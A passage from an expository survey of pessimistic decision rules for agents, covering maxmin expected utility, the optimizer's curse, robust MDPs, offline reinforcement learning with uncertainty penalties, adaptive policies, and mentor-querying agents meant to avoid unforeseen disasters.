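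Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) explain the choice in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* by giving the agent a set of priors. The agent evaluates each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the share of black balls in urn B could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a bet on either color has a 40% chance of winning in the worst case, compared with 50% in urn A.

Their theorem, which appeared in a journal in 1989, derives this rule from conditions on preferences. Several of the conditions are routine. Preferences must be complete and transitive, for example, and an option that is at least as good in every circumstance must not rank lower. Two conditions do most of the work:

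- *Uncertainty aversion.* If an agent is indifferent between two options, it must like a mixture of them at least as much. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or red in urn B wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains. The mixture is a hedge, and uncertainty aversion allows the agent to value it.
- *Certainty-independence.* Mixing two options with the same sure outcome must not change which of them the agent prefers, because a sure outcome can't hedge anything. Classical theory demands this for mixtures with any third option, and Gilboa and Schmeidler object that it thereby ignores hedging.

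An agent whose preferences meet all the conditions behaves as if it had a closed, convex set $C$ of priors and a utility function $u$, and ranked every option $f$ by

$$J(f)=\min_{P\in C}\mathbb E_P[u(f)].$$

Conversely, every agent that ranks options this way meets the conditions. Gilboa and Schmeidler see this as support for the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 recommended worst-case decisions when no prior is available.

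The conditions also help sort the five rules. For a fixed set of world-models, Cohen and Hutter's rule fits the theorem, with $C$ containing all probability distributions over the set. The mean of the worst tail also fits. Taking the worst 10% amounts to letting an imaginary adversary multiply the probability of any world-model by up to ten, as long as the total remains 1. The adversary raises B's probability from 0.05 to 0.5, which makes the novel route worth 0.45. Averaging with $-L$ needs only one prior, since all its caution is in the rewards.

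The quantile violates uncertainty aversion. Suppose two routes are each worth 0.9, except that each is worth 0 in one world-model with a probability of 8%, and these are two different world-models. The 10% quantile of each route is 0.9. If the robot sends half its parcels by each route, there is a 16% probability that half of them don't arrive, and the quantile falls to 0.45. The robot's score therefore falls when it spreads its risk. The lower confidence bound has a different defect when the penalty is a standard deviation, because possible gains also increase the penalty. A free lottery ticket that has a 5% posterior probability of being worth 1, and is otherwise worth 0, scores 0.05 − 0.22 = −0.17, so an agent that followed the rule would turn it down even though it can't lose by taking it.

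The theorem shows that one kind of pessimism is coherent, but it does not specify which priors belong in the set. It also does not require aversion to uncertainty, since an agent with only one prior meets all the conditions too.

### The optimizer's curse

Even an agent that is indifferent to uncertainty has reason to distrust the plan it rates highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to be lower than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options each have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the agent overestimates its chosen option by an average of 0.85.

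The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. It weakens more slowly than the original paper reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for options one standard deviation apart, and from 0.05 to 0.21 for options two standard deviations apart. The curse also grows with the number of options. Among 1,000 equally good ones, the highest estimate is about 3.2 standard deviations too high. A robot searching thousands of possible routes faces a similar problem, and its worst overestimates will tend to be of routes it knows little about.

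Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayes' rule. Suppose that the true values of the three options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the errors. The winning estimate is then 1.20 on average, while the winner's true value averages 0.60. Under Bayes' rule, the agent halves every estimate, which removes the disappointment on average. When some estimates are less reliable than others, the correction can also change which option wins. An estimate of 2 whose error has a standard deviation of 3 shrinks to 0.2, while an estimate of 1 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 0.8.

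This adjustment pulls every estimate toward the prior average. Like a lower confidence bound, it lowers high estimates most when the options are poorly known, but it also raises estimates that start below the prior average. An agent with an accurate prior doesn't need to value an option below its posterior average. In the two-route example, 0.855 is already the corrected estimate if B's probability really is 5%. The curse supports pessimism only to the extent that the prior may be wrong, because a thorough search will then find the plans that the prior overrates.

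### Robust planning and changes of mind

An agent that acts over many steps has to find the worst case for an entire plan. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, worked out how to do this for MDPs. Each state-action pair gets its own set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of plausible probabilities for the next state. The planner starts from the last step and works backwards, assuming the worst at each step:

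$$V_n(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a,s')+V_{n+1}(s')\big].$$

Taking the minimum is the only step added to ordinary planning. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that for suitable sets, such as those based on the likelihood of the data, this step adds hardly any computing time. In their path-planning example, the robust strategy had a much shorter worst-case travel time than the ordinary one, even when the planner had only a crude guess of how uncertain the probabilities were.

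Iyengar proves that the equation gives the true worst case if the sets have a property called rectangularity. If an imagined adversary picks the probabilities, rectangularity means that its pick at one step never restricts its later picks. When the robot doesn't know whether a ramp is dry or icy, a rectangular set lets the adversary make the ramp dry on the way out and icy on the way back if that would hurt the robot most. A set with only two world-models, one where the ramp is always dry and one where it is always icy, is not rectangular.

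Iyengar concedes that such an adversary is not always appropriate and finds the assumption particularly troublesome over an infinite horizon. Without it, however, the agent may abandon its own plans, which is one of the main objections to maxmin reasoning. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from an urn, out of the agent's sight. The share of black balls in the urn is somewhere between 20% and 80%, and the rest are red. The agent can either take a bet that pays 1 if the coin landed heads or take 0.4 for certain.

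1. Heads has a probability of 1/2 under every prior in the set. The bet is worth 0.5, so the agent plans to bet.
2. Before it does, an observer offers to tell it whether the coin and the ball match, where heads goes with black and tails with red.
3. If they match, the probability of heads equals the share of black balls. If they don't, it equals the share of red balls. Either may be as low as 0.2.
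4. So whatever the observer says, the bet now has a worst-case value of 0.2, and the agent takes the 0.4 instead.

An agent that foresees this would sacrifice up to 0.1 to avoid hearing the report. A Bayesian agent never has a reason to sacrifice anything to avoid information, since at worst it can stick to its earlier plan. The pessimistic agent could also stick to its plan, because betting on heads regardless of the report is still worth 0.5 when evaluated in advance, but it evaluates the bet again after hearing the report.

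Rectangularity removes the conflict by letting the adversary choose one share of black balls for the case of a match and another for the case of no match. The adversary can then make heads improbable in both cases, so the set contains a prior under which the fair coin lands heads 20% of the time. The agent therefore values the bet at 0.2 from the start and takes the 0.4, whether or not it hears the report. It no longer changes its mind or refuses information, but it gives up a gamble whose odds it knew.

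Another reply is to choose a complete plan in advance and keep to it. This preserves the bet on heads, but a long-lived agent would have to decide at the start how to respond to everything that might happen. Cohen and Hutter's agent does neither. Its set of whole world-models need not be rectangular, and at every step it recomputes the set, makes a new plan and carries out only the first action. The definition does not rule out reversals like the one in the example. A reversal toward the familiar action may be tolerable for safety, but an incentive to avoid information is more worrying in an agent whose caution is supposed to depend on what it knows.

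### Models that leave things open

Each of these methods needs world-models, or sets of probabilities, that include the truth. A world-model that described a busy warehouse exactly would have to predict everyone who works there. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), part of a research programme called infra-Bayesianism, a model can leave unspecified what it can't predict. A model $M$ gives each action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of probability distributions over observations. The environment may follow any distribution in the set, and the distribution can change every time and depend on what the agent has done before. For a household robot, the sets could be narrow for the movement of its own arm and wide for the behavior of people.

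A model is true if the environment always stays within its sets, so several models may be true at once. Realizability then requires only that the class contain a true model, which is much easier to satisfy than requiring a model that describes the environment exactly.

The agent's comparison for regret changes accordingly. The worst-case expected reward of an action is

$$f^M(a)=\min_{p\in M(a)}\mathbb E_{o\sim p}[r(a,o)],$$

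and regret against a true model $M$ after $T$ rounds is $T\cdot\max_a f^M(a)$ minus the agent's expected total reward, in the least favorable environment that $M$ allows. The agent therefore has to do about as well as the best worst-case guarantee available to someone who knew $M$. Appel and Kosoy avoid the more ambitious comparison with the best policy in hindsight because, for some environments of this kind, it makes the unavoidable regret grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

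This form of pessimism does not always discourage exploration. In a version of the two-route example where the agent chooses a route every day, suppose first that A and B are separate models. Always taking the familiar route then gives a regret of 0.3 per day when A is true, so the agent has to try the novel route to keep its regret sublinear. If a single model instead leaves the novel route's value open anywhere from 0 to 0.9, the best guarantee is the familiar route's 0.6, and an agent that never tries the novel route has no regret. The agent therefore explores to find out which model is true, and assumes the worst about whatever the true model leaves open. If the class contains both this vague model and A, and A is true, the agent's average daily reward must approach 0.9 in the long run.

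For environments with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of length $H$, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, up to logarithmic factors. The previous bound was of order $H^2\sqrt[3]{SAT^2}$. The new bound grows more slowly with $T$ but faster with $S$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is smaller only when $T$ is above $S^7A/H^6$. With 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, this threshold is 40 episodes for 10 states and 400 million episodes for 100 states.

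The algorithm behind the bound is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one could achieve the same dependence on $T$. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies computational efficiency in the simpler case of bandits. The bound relies on episodes and, like other such bounds, gives no protection against lasting traps.

### Who decides what is plausible?

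All these rules require the designer to choose a number or a set, and that choice can determine the outcome. The robot in the example has the same beliefs at β = 0.90 and β = 0.97, so any difference in what it does comes from β. A critic might conclude that pessimism only moves the decision from the agent to whoever sets β.

Robust MDP methods commonly derive the uncertainty set from data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses an observed history to construct a confidence region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, then finds the policy with the best worst case over that region. The designer has to choose only this probability. If the region contains the true parameters with 95% probability, the policy will earn at least its pessimistic value with the same probability. Cohen and Hutter's β has a similar meaning within the agent's own beliefs. Their set holds more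 than β of the posterior, so the agent assigns a probability above β that the plan's true value is at least its pessimistic value.

Neither answer helps much with dangers that the agent has never encountered. Cohen and Hutter point out that much of the work on robust MDPs assumes approximate knowledge of the probabilities in every state, and gathering that knowledge would mean experiencing the failures that the policy should avoid. Without such data, the confidence region must either be wide or rest on assumptions about how unfamiliar states resemble familiar ones. In the Bayesian version, the probability of an unseen danger comes largely from the prior.

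The designer therefore has to judge how small a probability of disaster should be enough to stop the agent. An averaging agent refuses the novel route at a disaster probability of 1% only if $L$ exceeds about 29, and at 0.1% only if $L$ exceeds about 299. Under the worst-case rule with only two world-models, β would have to be at least 0.99 for the 1% case and 0.999 for the 0.1% case. The designer of a plain Bayesian agent makes the same judgement implicitly when choosing the prior and the rewards.

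Raising β indefinitely doesn't solve the problem, because if the class of world-models is rich, the set will eventually include models in which the familiar route is also worthless. If every plan has a worst case of 0, the rule can't be used to choose between them.

The robot's refusal can be temporary. At β = 0.97, it would accept the novel route after a single observation 1.71 times as probable under A as under B, since that would raise A's posterior above 0.97. A report from another robot might be enough. But if the robot can only get such an observation by driving the novel route, it will never get one on its own.

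## What does pessimism guarantee when the data are fixed?

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of human driving. Unlike the robot that refuses the novel route but could still try it later, the agent cannot collect more data during training. Optimism then loses its usual justification, because the agent cannot try an uncertain action and learn from a bad result.

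Suppose a dataset records two arms of a bandit whose rewards are always 0 or 1. Someone tried arm A 1,000 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and arm B twice, with an average of 1.0. A greedy rule picks the arm with the higher average, which is B. A pessimistic rule compares lower confidence bounds. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded rewards is likely to stray from its true value, and for $n$ trials it gives a one-sided 95% penalty of

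$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

The penalty is 0.04 for A and 0.87 for B, so the lower bounds are 0.56 and 0.13, and the pessimistic rule picks A. Arm B would have needed eight successes and no failures to overtake A.

A Bayesian agent that averages over its posterior could pick either A or B depending on its prior, because two trials are too few to correct a mistaken prior. With a uniform prior, it expects a reward of 0.75 from B after two successes, so it picks B. If it starts as though it had already seen B fail twice, it expects only 0.5 after the same two successes and picks A.

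### Where the greedy rule fails

Two successes in two trials could easily be luck. An arm with a true average of 0.3 produces them 9% of the time, and a dataset with many rarely tried arms will nearly always contain a lucky one. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bandit whose best arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while every other arm gives 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. If the data contain 990 trials of the best arm and one trial each of ten others, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten shows a reward of 1. The greedy rule then picks such an arm and gets an average reward of 0.25 instead of 0.5. A pessimistic rule stays with the best arm, because the lower bound after a single trial is below zero even if the trial succeeded.

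More data of the same kind may not help the greedy rule. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any number of trials $N$ from 500 up, there is a bandit in which the greedy rule loses almost 0.3 on average, even though each trial in the dataset has a more than 90% chance of testing the best arm. Under the same conditions, the pessimistic rule's loss shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$.

### Pessimistic value iteration

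When a task has many steps, overestimates do more damage, because the estimated value of an action includes the estimated values of the states it leads to. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyze an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. Its dataset consists of $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At step $h$ it does the following:

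1. For every state and action, it uses the data to estimate the expected reward plus the value $\hat V_{h+1}$ of the next state. After the last step this value is 0.
2. It subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, which is larger where the data are scarcer.
3. It limits the result to the range from 0 to $H-h+1$, since the remaining steps cannot yield more than that. The outcome is the pessimistic value $\hat Q_h(s,a)$.
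4. In each state it chooses the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, and that highest value becomes $\hat V_h(s)$.

The penalty $\Gamma_h$ is the exploration bonus of an optimistic algorithm with its sign reversed. It must be large enough that, with probability at least $1-\xi$, the estimates in step 1 are off by at most $\Gamma_h$ for all states, actions and time steps.

To see what the penalty achieves, let $\iota_h(s,a)$ be the amount by which the algorithm underestimates an action: the true expected reward plus $\hat V_{h+1}$, minus $\hat Q_h(s,a)$. A negative $\iota_h$ is an overestimate. Jin and colleagues show that the loss of the learned policy $\hat\pi$, compared with the optimal policy $\pi^*$, is exactly

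$$\underbrace{-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}}+\underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi^*)-\hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{optimization error}} .$$

- *Spurious correlation* is the total overestimation along the path that the learned policy takes. The algorithm chose that policy for its high estimates, so this is the optimizer's curse again, accumulated over $H$ steps.
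- *Intrinsic uncertainty* is the total underestimation along the path of the optimal policy. The optimal policy is a fact about the environment and doesn't depend on the data, so selection cannot inflate this part.
- *Optimization error* is never positive here, because the algorithm picks the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$ in every state.

An estimate that is wrong by at most $\Gamma_h$ cannot be too high once the algorithm has subtracted $\Gamma_h$ from it. So $\iota_h$ is never negative, and spurious correlation can no longer add to the loss. The price is that the algorithm may now underestimate an action by up to $2\Gamma_h$, which gives the bound

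$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\ \le\ 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

In the two-arm example, if A is the better arm, the rule loses at most 0.08, twice A's penalty, with a probability of at least 90%. If B is better, the same formula gives a bound of 1.73, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1.

When $\iota_h$ is never negative, the learned policy's average return is also at least its pessimistic value $\hat V_1$, as in robust planning. A designer can compute $\hat V_1$ before deployment, but not the bound on the loss, because that bound depends on an unknown optimal policy.

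### Why covering one good policy is enough

The bound adds up penalties only along the path of the optimal policy, so it doesn't matter how well the dataset covers anything else. Only a good action that is rare in the data can cause a loss. The penalty makes the agent avoid bad actions that are rare, and the agent has accurate estimates of how bad the common ones are.

Most earlier theory assumed that the data covered every state and action, or at least everything that any policy might visit. Jin and colleagues point out that real datasets often lack this coverage. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) had already dropped the assumption in certain settings in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, showing that an algorithm with a more conservative value update can find approximately the best policy within the part of the environment that the data cover.

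Suppose a delivery company has logged 100,000 trips, of which 1,000 followed the best route and the rest a poor one. In a deterministic environment, the penalty on the best route is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times that route appears in the data. The guarantee is therefore almost the same as if the company had kept only the 1,000 good trips, even though the agent isn't told which trips those are. An agent trained this way can do much better than the drivers who produced its data.

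Jin and colleagues derive a concrete rate for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features of the state and action. If the data cover the optimal policy, the loss is at most of order $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving this bound takes four times as many episodes. They also prove a lower bound that holds for all algorithms and matches their general guarantee up to a factor of order $dH$ and logarithms.

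The guarantee requires the data to come from the environment in which the agent will act, but whoever collected the data may have chosen actions in any way, even maliciously. In a linear MDP, the guarantee also requires the rewards and transitions to be linear in the given features, which is a form of realizability.

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with $C^*$, the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the optimal policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. Data from a perfect expert have $C^*=1$. If the optimal policy spends 10% of its time on a stretch of road that makes up 1% of the data, $C^*$ is at least 10. The table gives their results up to constants and logarithms. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees one of $S$ contexts before it chooses an arm. For MDPs, the loss is in total discounted reward, which can be as high as $1/(1-\gamma)$.

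| Setting | Loss of the pessimistic rule | Lower bound for any rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, $C^*\ge 2$ | $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ | $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ |
| Bandit, $1<C^*<2$ | $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ | falls exponentially with $N$ |
| Contextual bandit, $S\ge2$ | $\sqrt{S(C^*-1)/N}+S/N$ | $\sqrt{S(C^*-1)/N}+S/N$ |
| MDP, $C^*\ge 1+1/N$ | $\sqrt{SC^*/((1-\gamma)^5N)}$ | $\sqrt{S(C^*-1)/((1-\gamma)^3N)}+S/((1-\gamma)^2N)$ |

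In the second row, pessimism is far from the best choice. If $C^*$ is below 2, the best arm makes up more than half of the trials on average, and an agent can find it by picking the most frequent arm, without looking at the rewards. With 100 trials and a best arm that makes up 80% of them on average, this rule has an expected loss of at most $2 \times 10^{-10}$. The rule fails completely when $C^*$ is above 2.

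The pessimistic rule becomes this kind of imitation if the designer makes the penalty very large, and the greedy rule if the penalty is zero. But Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting gives the best rate for both $C^*=1.5$ and $C^*=6$. A designer who knows that a competent expert collected the data is better off imitating the expert.

Pessimism still provides a guarantee when the data don't cover the optimal policy. In the bandit case, the chosen arm is nearly as good as any arm that the data cover well. If every well-covered arm is poor, though, the agent will choose a poor one.

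### Is optimism just as good?

These results show that pessimism works when the data cover a good policy. They don't show that other rules work less well. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare rules that pick the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average reward in the data and $n_i$ its number of trials. A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, a positive $\alpha$ makes it optimistic, and with $\alpha=0$ it is greedy. The numbers of trials are fixed in advance, every arm has at least one, and true averages lie between 0 and 1.

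Xiao and colleagues prove that all these rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, as long as $\alpha$ stays within the range of an ordinary confidence bound. This means that no algorithm has a much smaller loss in its own worst case. The worst-case loss is of order $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of trials of the least-tried arm. A pessimist does worst when that arm is the best one, and an optimist does worst when it is bad. In both cases, the loss is limited only by how accurately the data let us estimate that arm's value. The result is compatible with the greedy rule's failure in the example with ten rarely tried arms, because $n_{\min}$ is 1 there and no rule has a useful worst-case guarantee.

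The rules behave very differently on particular problems. Pessimism does well if at least one good arm has many trials. Optimism needs many trials of every arm that is worse than some good one, so that it can rule them all out. If the data come from someone who tried all the bad arms many times and the good ones hardly at all, an optimistic rule will pick a good arm and a pessimistic rule will pick a bad one.

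The condition for optimism is usually harder to meet. Suppose a random half of the arms have unlimited data and the others have a single trial each. With ten arms, the probability that pessimism has a lower upper bound on its loss than optimism is at least 99.6%. With two arms, that probability is only guaranteed to be at least 50%. This compares bounds rather than actual losses, but simulations by Xiao and colleagues showed the same pattern. Each rule did better on half of the two-armed problems, and the share of problems on which pessimism did best approached 100% as the number of arms grew.

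Xiao and colleagues prove that, when the data are fixed, no algorithm comes close to the best possible result on every problem, as some algorithms do in online bandits, at least in the long run. For example, suppose two problems mirror each other, with arm 1 better in one and arm 2 better in the other. A rule biased toward arm 1 hardly ever makes a mistake on the problem where arm 1 is better. A rule that treats the arms alike makes few mistakes on either problem, but still many times more than the biased rule makes on the problem where arm 1 is better. The ratio grows without limit as the data increase.

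Justifying pessimism therefore requires a criterion that gives some problems more weight than others. Xiao and colleagues propose dividing the loss on each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best arm's value when one already knows which arm is best. By this measure, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a factor that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of trials, while the greedy and optimistic rules do worse by an unbounded factor. The lower bound of Jin and colleagues similarly divides the loss by a measure of how badly the data cover the optimal policy.

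This criterion rewards rules that do well when the data are informative about the best option, so it favors pessimism more or less by design. Whether it is the right criterion depends on where the data come from. Doctors and drivers try to choose well, so their records should contain many good actions. We have no such reason to expect as many in a dataset from a random or incompetent policy.

Safety is another reason for pessimism, and the minimax comparison leaves it out. Suppose B might wreck the warehouse, so that true averages can range from −100 to 1, while the 1,000 trials have established that A is worth about 0.6. The agent can then lose at most about 0.4 by staying with A, but as much as about 100.6 by choosing B. Optimism and pessimism are equivalent in the worst case over all problems, including those where the familiar arm is halfway down the range. An agent that knows its familiar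 arm is close to the best possible has little to gain from optimism.

### Policies that adapt after deployment

All these algorithms return a fixed policy, which treats a given state the same way no matter what has happened since deployment. But an agent trained on fixed data can still observe what happens after deployment. In *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argue that a good policy should use these observations, and that a fixed policy can be arbitrarily far from the best one, however cautious it is.

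One of their examples is a room with four doors, only one of them unlocked. At the start of each episode, the agent sees an image whose category indicates the right door, and the dataset contains a limited number of such images. Suppose the agent recognizes 70% of new images correctly. On the other 30%, a fixed deterministic policy walks to a locked door and, because its state hasn't changed, tries the same door until the episode ends. Extra pessimism doesn't help, because the agent's best guess is still the same door. An adaptive policy tries a different door after each failure and gets out within four attempts.

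In Bayesian terms, the agent faces the Bayes-adaptive problem that Duff studied, with the posterior from the dataset as its starting belief. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden, and here the hidden part is which MDP the agent is in.

They prove that the best policy needs only the current state and the factor by which the agent's experience since deployment has changed the probability of each MDP. A full posterior over MDPs is impractical to compute, so their algorithm uses an ensemble of value functions and gives the policy weights showing which members still fit what the agent has observed.

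Another of their examples shows that the value of adaptation depends on whether the agent can turn back. A navigation agent has plenty of data on a main road and little on a side street. The main road takes 30 minutes, and the side street takes 15 if it is passable. If it isn't, the agent can go back and take the main road, arriving after 40 minutes in total. A pessimistic agent always takes the main road, but an adaptive agent does better on average by trying the side street first if the chance that it is passable exceeds 40%. If the side street is too narrow to turn around in, being able to adapt doesn't help.

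### Removing the penalty altogether

NEUBAY ("neutral Bayesian") is the algorithm with the strongest results for this approach so far. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* with a two-armed bandit. The dataset contains only one arm, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. After training, the agent plays 100 rounds. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, it plays the arm from the dataset every time and collects a total reward of about 50. Without a penalty, it tries the unknown arm for a while and then commits to whichever arm seems better.

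An agent that spent ten rounds trying the unknown arm would earn about 46 if that arm pays 0.1 and about 90 if it pays 0.9. In the experiment by Ni and colleagues, the Bayesian agent likewise did slightly worse than the conservative one when the unknown arm was worse than the known arm, and clearly better when it was better.

On larger problems, dropping the penalty brings back overestimation. Learning algorithms usually estimate an action's value from a few steps of reward plus the estimated value of the state reached at the end. Errors in the end state's estimated value feed back into later estimates. Ni and colleagues reduce the problem by having the agent simulate many more steps. After $H$ steps, the end state's estimated value is weighted by $\gamma^H$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For $\gamma=0.99$, this weight is 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. Their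 algorithm, NEUBAY, routinely simulates 64 to 512 steps, and variants with short horizons failed because they severely overestimated values.

Small errors in a world-model add up from step to step in long imagined sequences. NEUBAY trains an ensemble of world-models as a rough substitute for a posterior. It picks one model for each imagined sequence and ends the sequence when the models disagree by more than a set threshold. So uncertainty still limits how far ahead the agent looks, but it doesn't directly lower the value of an action. The agent also has a memory, so it can act on what it finds out during deployment.

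Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from D4RL and NeoRL, two standard benchmarks for offline reinforcement learning. Overall, it performed about as well as the leading conservative algorithms and outperformed other Bayesian-inspired methods. It set a new best result on 7 of the 33 datasets. It did best where the recorded behavior was poor, or was of medium quality and covered a moderate range of actions. This fits the bandit example, in which exploration helps if the data lack the best action and otherwise wastes time.

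The results show that an agent can perform well on average without explicit pessimism, but they don't establish that such an agent is safe. An average return can hide a few very bad episodes, and a failed episode in a benchmark does no lasting damage.

### Pessimism within a Bayesian belief

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) keeps the pessimism and makes it easier to adjust. It, too, starts with an ensemble of world-models. For each state and action, the algorithm ranks the models by $q_i$, the value that model $i$ predicts for what comes next. It then keeps the $k$ lowest and averages these with weights proportional to $e^{-q_i/\lambda}$, so lower predictions get more weight.

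Suppose five models predict values of 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The worst case is 0.1 and the average is 0.66. With $k=3$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the three lowest predictions get weights of 62%, 23% and 15%, which gives an estimate of 0.32. Lin and colleagues prove that the estimate never falls when $k$ increases, so the designer can move gradually from the worst case toward the average. Because the algorithm ranks the models separately for each state and action, an imagined adversary can switch models from one step to the next, as with the rectangular sets used in robust planning.

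The estimate is meant to be a lower bound on the policy's true value. If the true environment is certain to be in the ensemble, the estimate exceeds the true value on average by no more than $\lambda\gamma\ln k/(1-\gamma)$, which is zero for $k=1$. Lin and colleagues consider this condition easy to satisfy when the data have enough coverage and the ensemble comes from a large pool of models. It is harder to satisfy for states that the data hardly cover, which are the states where one would want a lower bound.

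They too report the best results to date on D4RL and on benchmarks with random dynamics. Their policy depends only on the current state, so it does not adapt after deployment. Record scores have been reported both for a method that removes the penalty and for one that refines it, so the benchmarks don't show which principle is better.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) broaden the case for adaptation in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a policy that will keep learning after deployment should be judged by how well it can improve as well as by how well it performs at first. A conservative policy may give an unfamiliar action a probability close to zero, so it seldom tries the action in later training and may never learn that the action was good. They also point out that if the environment changes after data collection, the guarantees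 of pessimistic value iteration no longer apply, and a policy that reacts to what it observes has an advantage.

This position paper offers arguments rather than new experiments. Its position is compatible with caution, since an adaptive policy can also be risk-averse and use what it observes to decide when an unfamiliar action has become acceptable.

### When to use which

The best choice in the two-arm dataset from the beginning depends heavily on what happens after training. Under the skeptical prior, B has an expected reward of 0.5 and a 32% chance of being better than A's 0.6. If the agent has to choose one arm and keep it for 1,000 rounds, it should choose A under both pessimism and Bayesian averaging, since A earns 600 on average and B earns 500.

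If the agent can switch between the arms at any time, it can try B for 50 rounds to learn more, which lowers its expected reward by 5. If those rounds were enough to show which arm is better, the agent would gain about 35 over the remaining 950. A fixed pessimistic policy forgoes this gain.

Now suppose each trial of B also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently breaking the machine. Over 50 trials, the chance of a breakdown is about 5%, and the expected loss of about 30 cancels the whole net gain. The test is worthwhile only if the agent has good reason to believe the risk per trial is smaller than one in a thousand, and two past trials without a breakdown are too few to justify that belief.

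A fixed pessimistic policy therefore makes most sense when the data contain at least one good way of doing the task and the deployed agent either isn't allowed to experiment or could do permanent damage by experimenting. One example is dosing a dangerous drug from hospital records. An adaptive Bayesian policy makes more sense when the recorded behavior is poor, the agent quickly sees the results of its actions, and it can undo its mistakes. An example is a warehouse robot that can always back out of an aisle.

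The hardest case is when the data cover only bad policies and mistakes in the environment are permanent. A pessimistic algorithm will then find roughly the best of those policies. An adaptive agent could improve on them only by taking actions whose dangers nobody has recorded.

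## Can an agent be kept from causing a disaster nobody described?

A designer who knows that a warehouse robot could flood the building by hitting the sprinkler valve can forbid the robot to go near the valve. But nobody can write such a rule for a failure that nobody has thought of, and no dataset contains a warning of a failure that has never happened. Cohen and Hutter, and later Ebtekar and Cohen, try to prevent such failures by making the agent wary of anything new. Such an agent needs some way to learn other than trying new things itself, so both designs include a mentor, a human or a trusted policy that can choose an action in the agent's place. The agents are idealized in that they hold exact posteriors over infinitely many world-models, which no real computer can do, but this allows the theorems about them to cover environments in which no situation repeats.

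### When the agent asks its mentor

Left alone, Cohen and Hutter's agent, which plans for the worst case over the top β of its posterior, could keep to a familiar routine forever. So at each step it considers letting the mentor act, and for this it needs an estimate of how well the mentor would do. It keeps a second posterior, over policies that the mentor might be following, and updates it only on steps where the mentor acted. Each step then goes as follows:

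1. The agent calculates $Y$, the highest pessimistic value that any plan has.
2. It draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random from its two posteriors. It calculates $X$, the value of that mentor policy in that world-model.
3. It draws a random positive margin $Z$, for example uniformly between 0 and 2.
4. It hands the step to the mentor if $X>Y+Z$ or if $Y=0$. Otherwise it takes the first action of its own plan.

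With $X=0.8$ and $Y=0.3$, the agent asks the mentor 25% of the time. Because $Z$ can be arbitrarily small, the agent has some chance of asking even when the mentor's advantage is slight.

The condition $Y=0$ is there for safety. It holds when, for every available plan, there is at least one plausible world-model in which the agent never receives any reward again. Cohen and Hutter assume that actual rewards never fall below some small positive number, so the agent considers a reward of 0 possible but never receives one.

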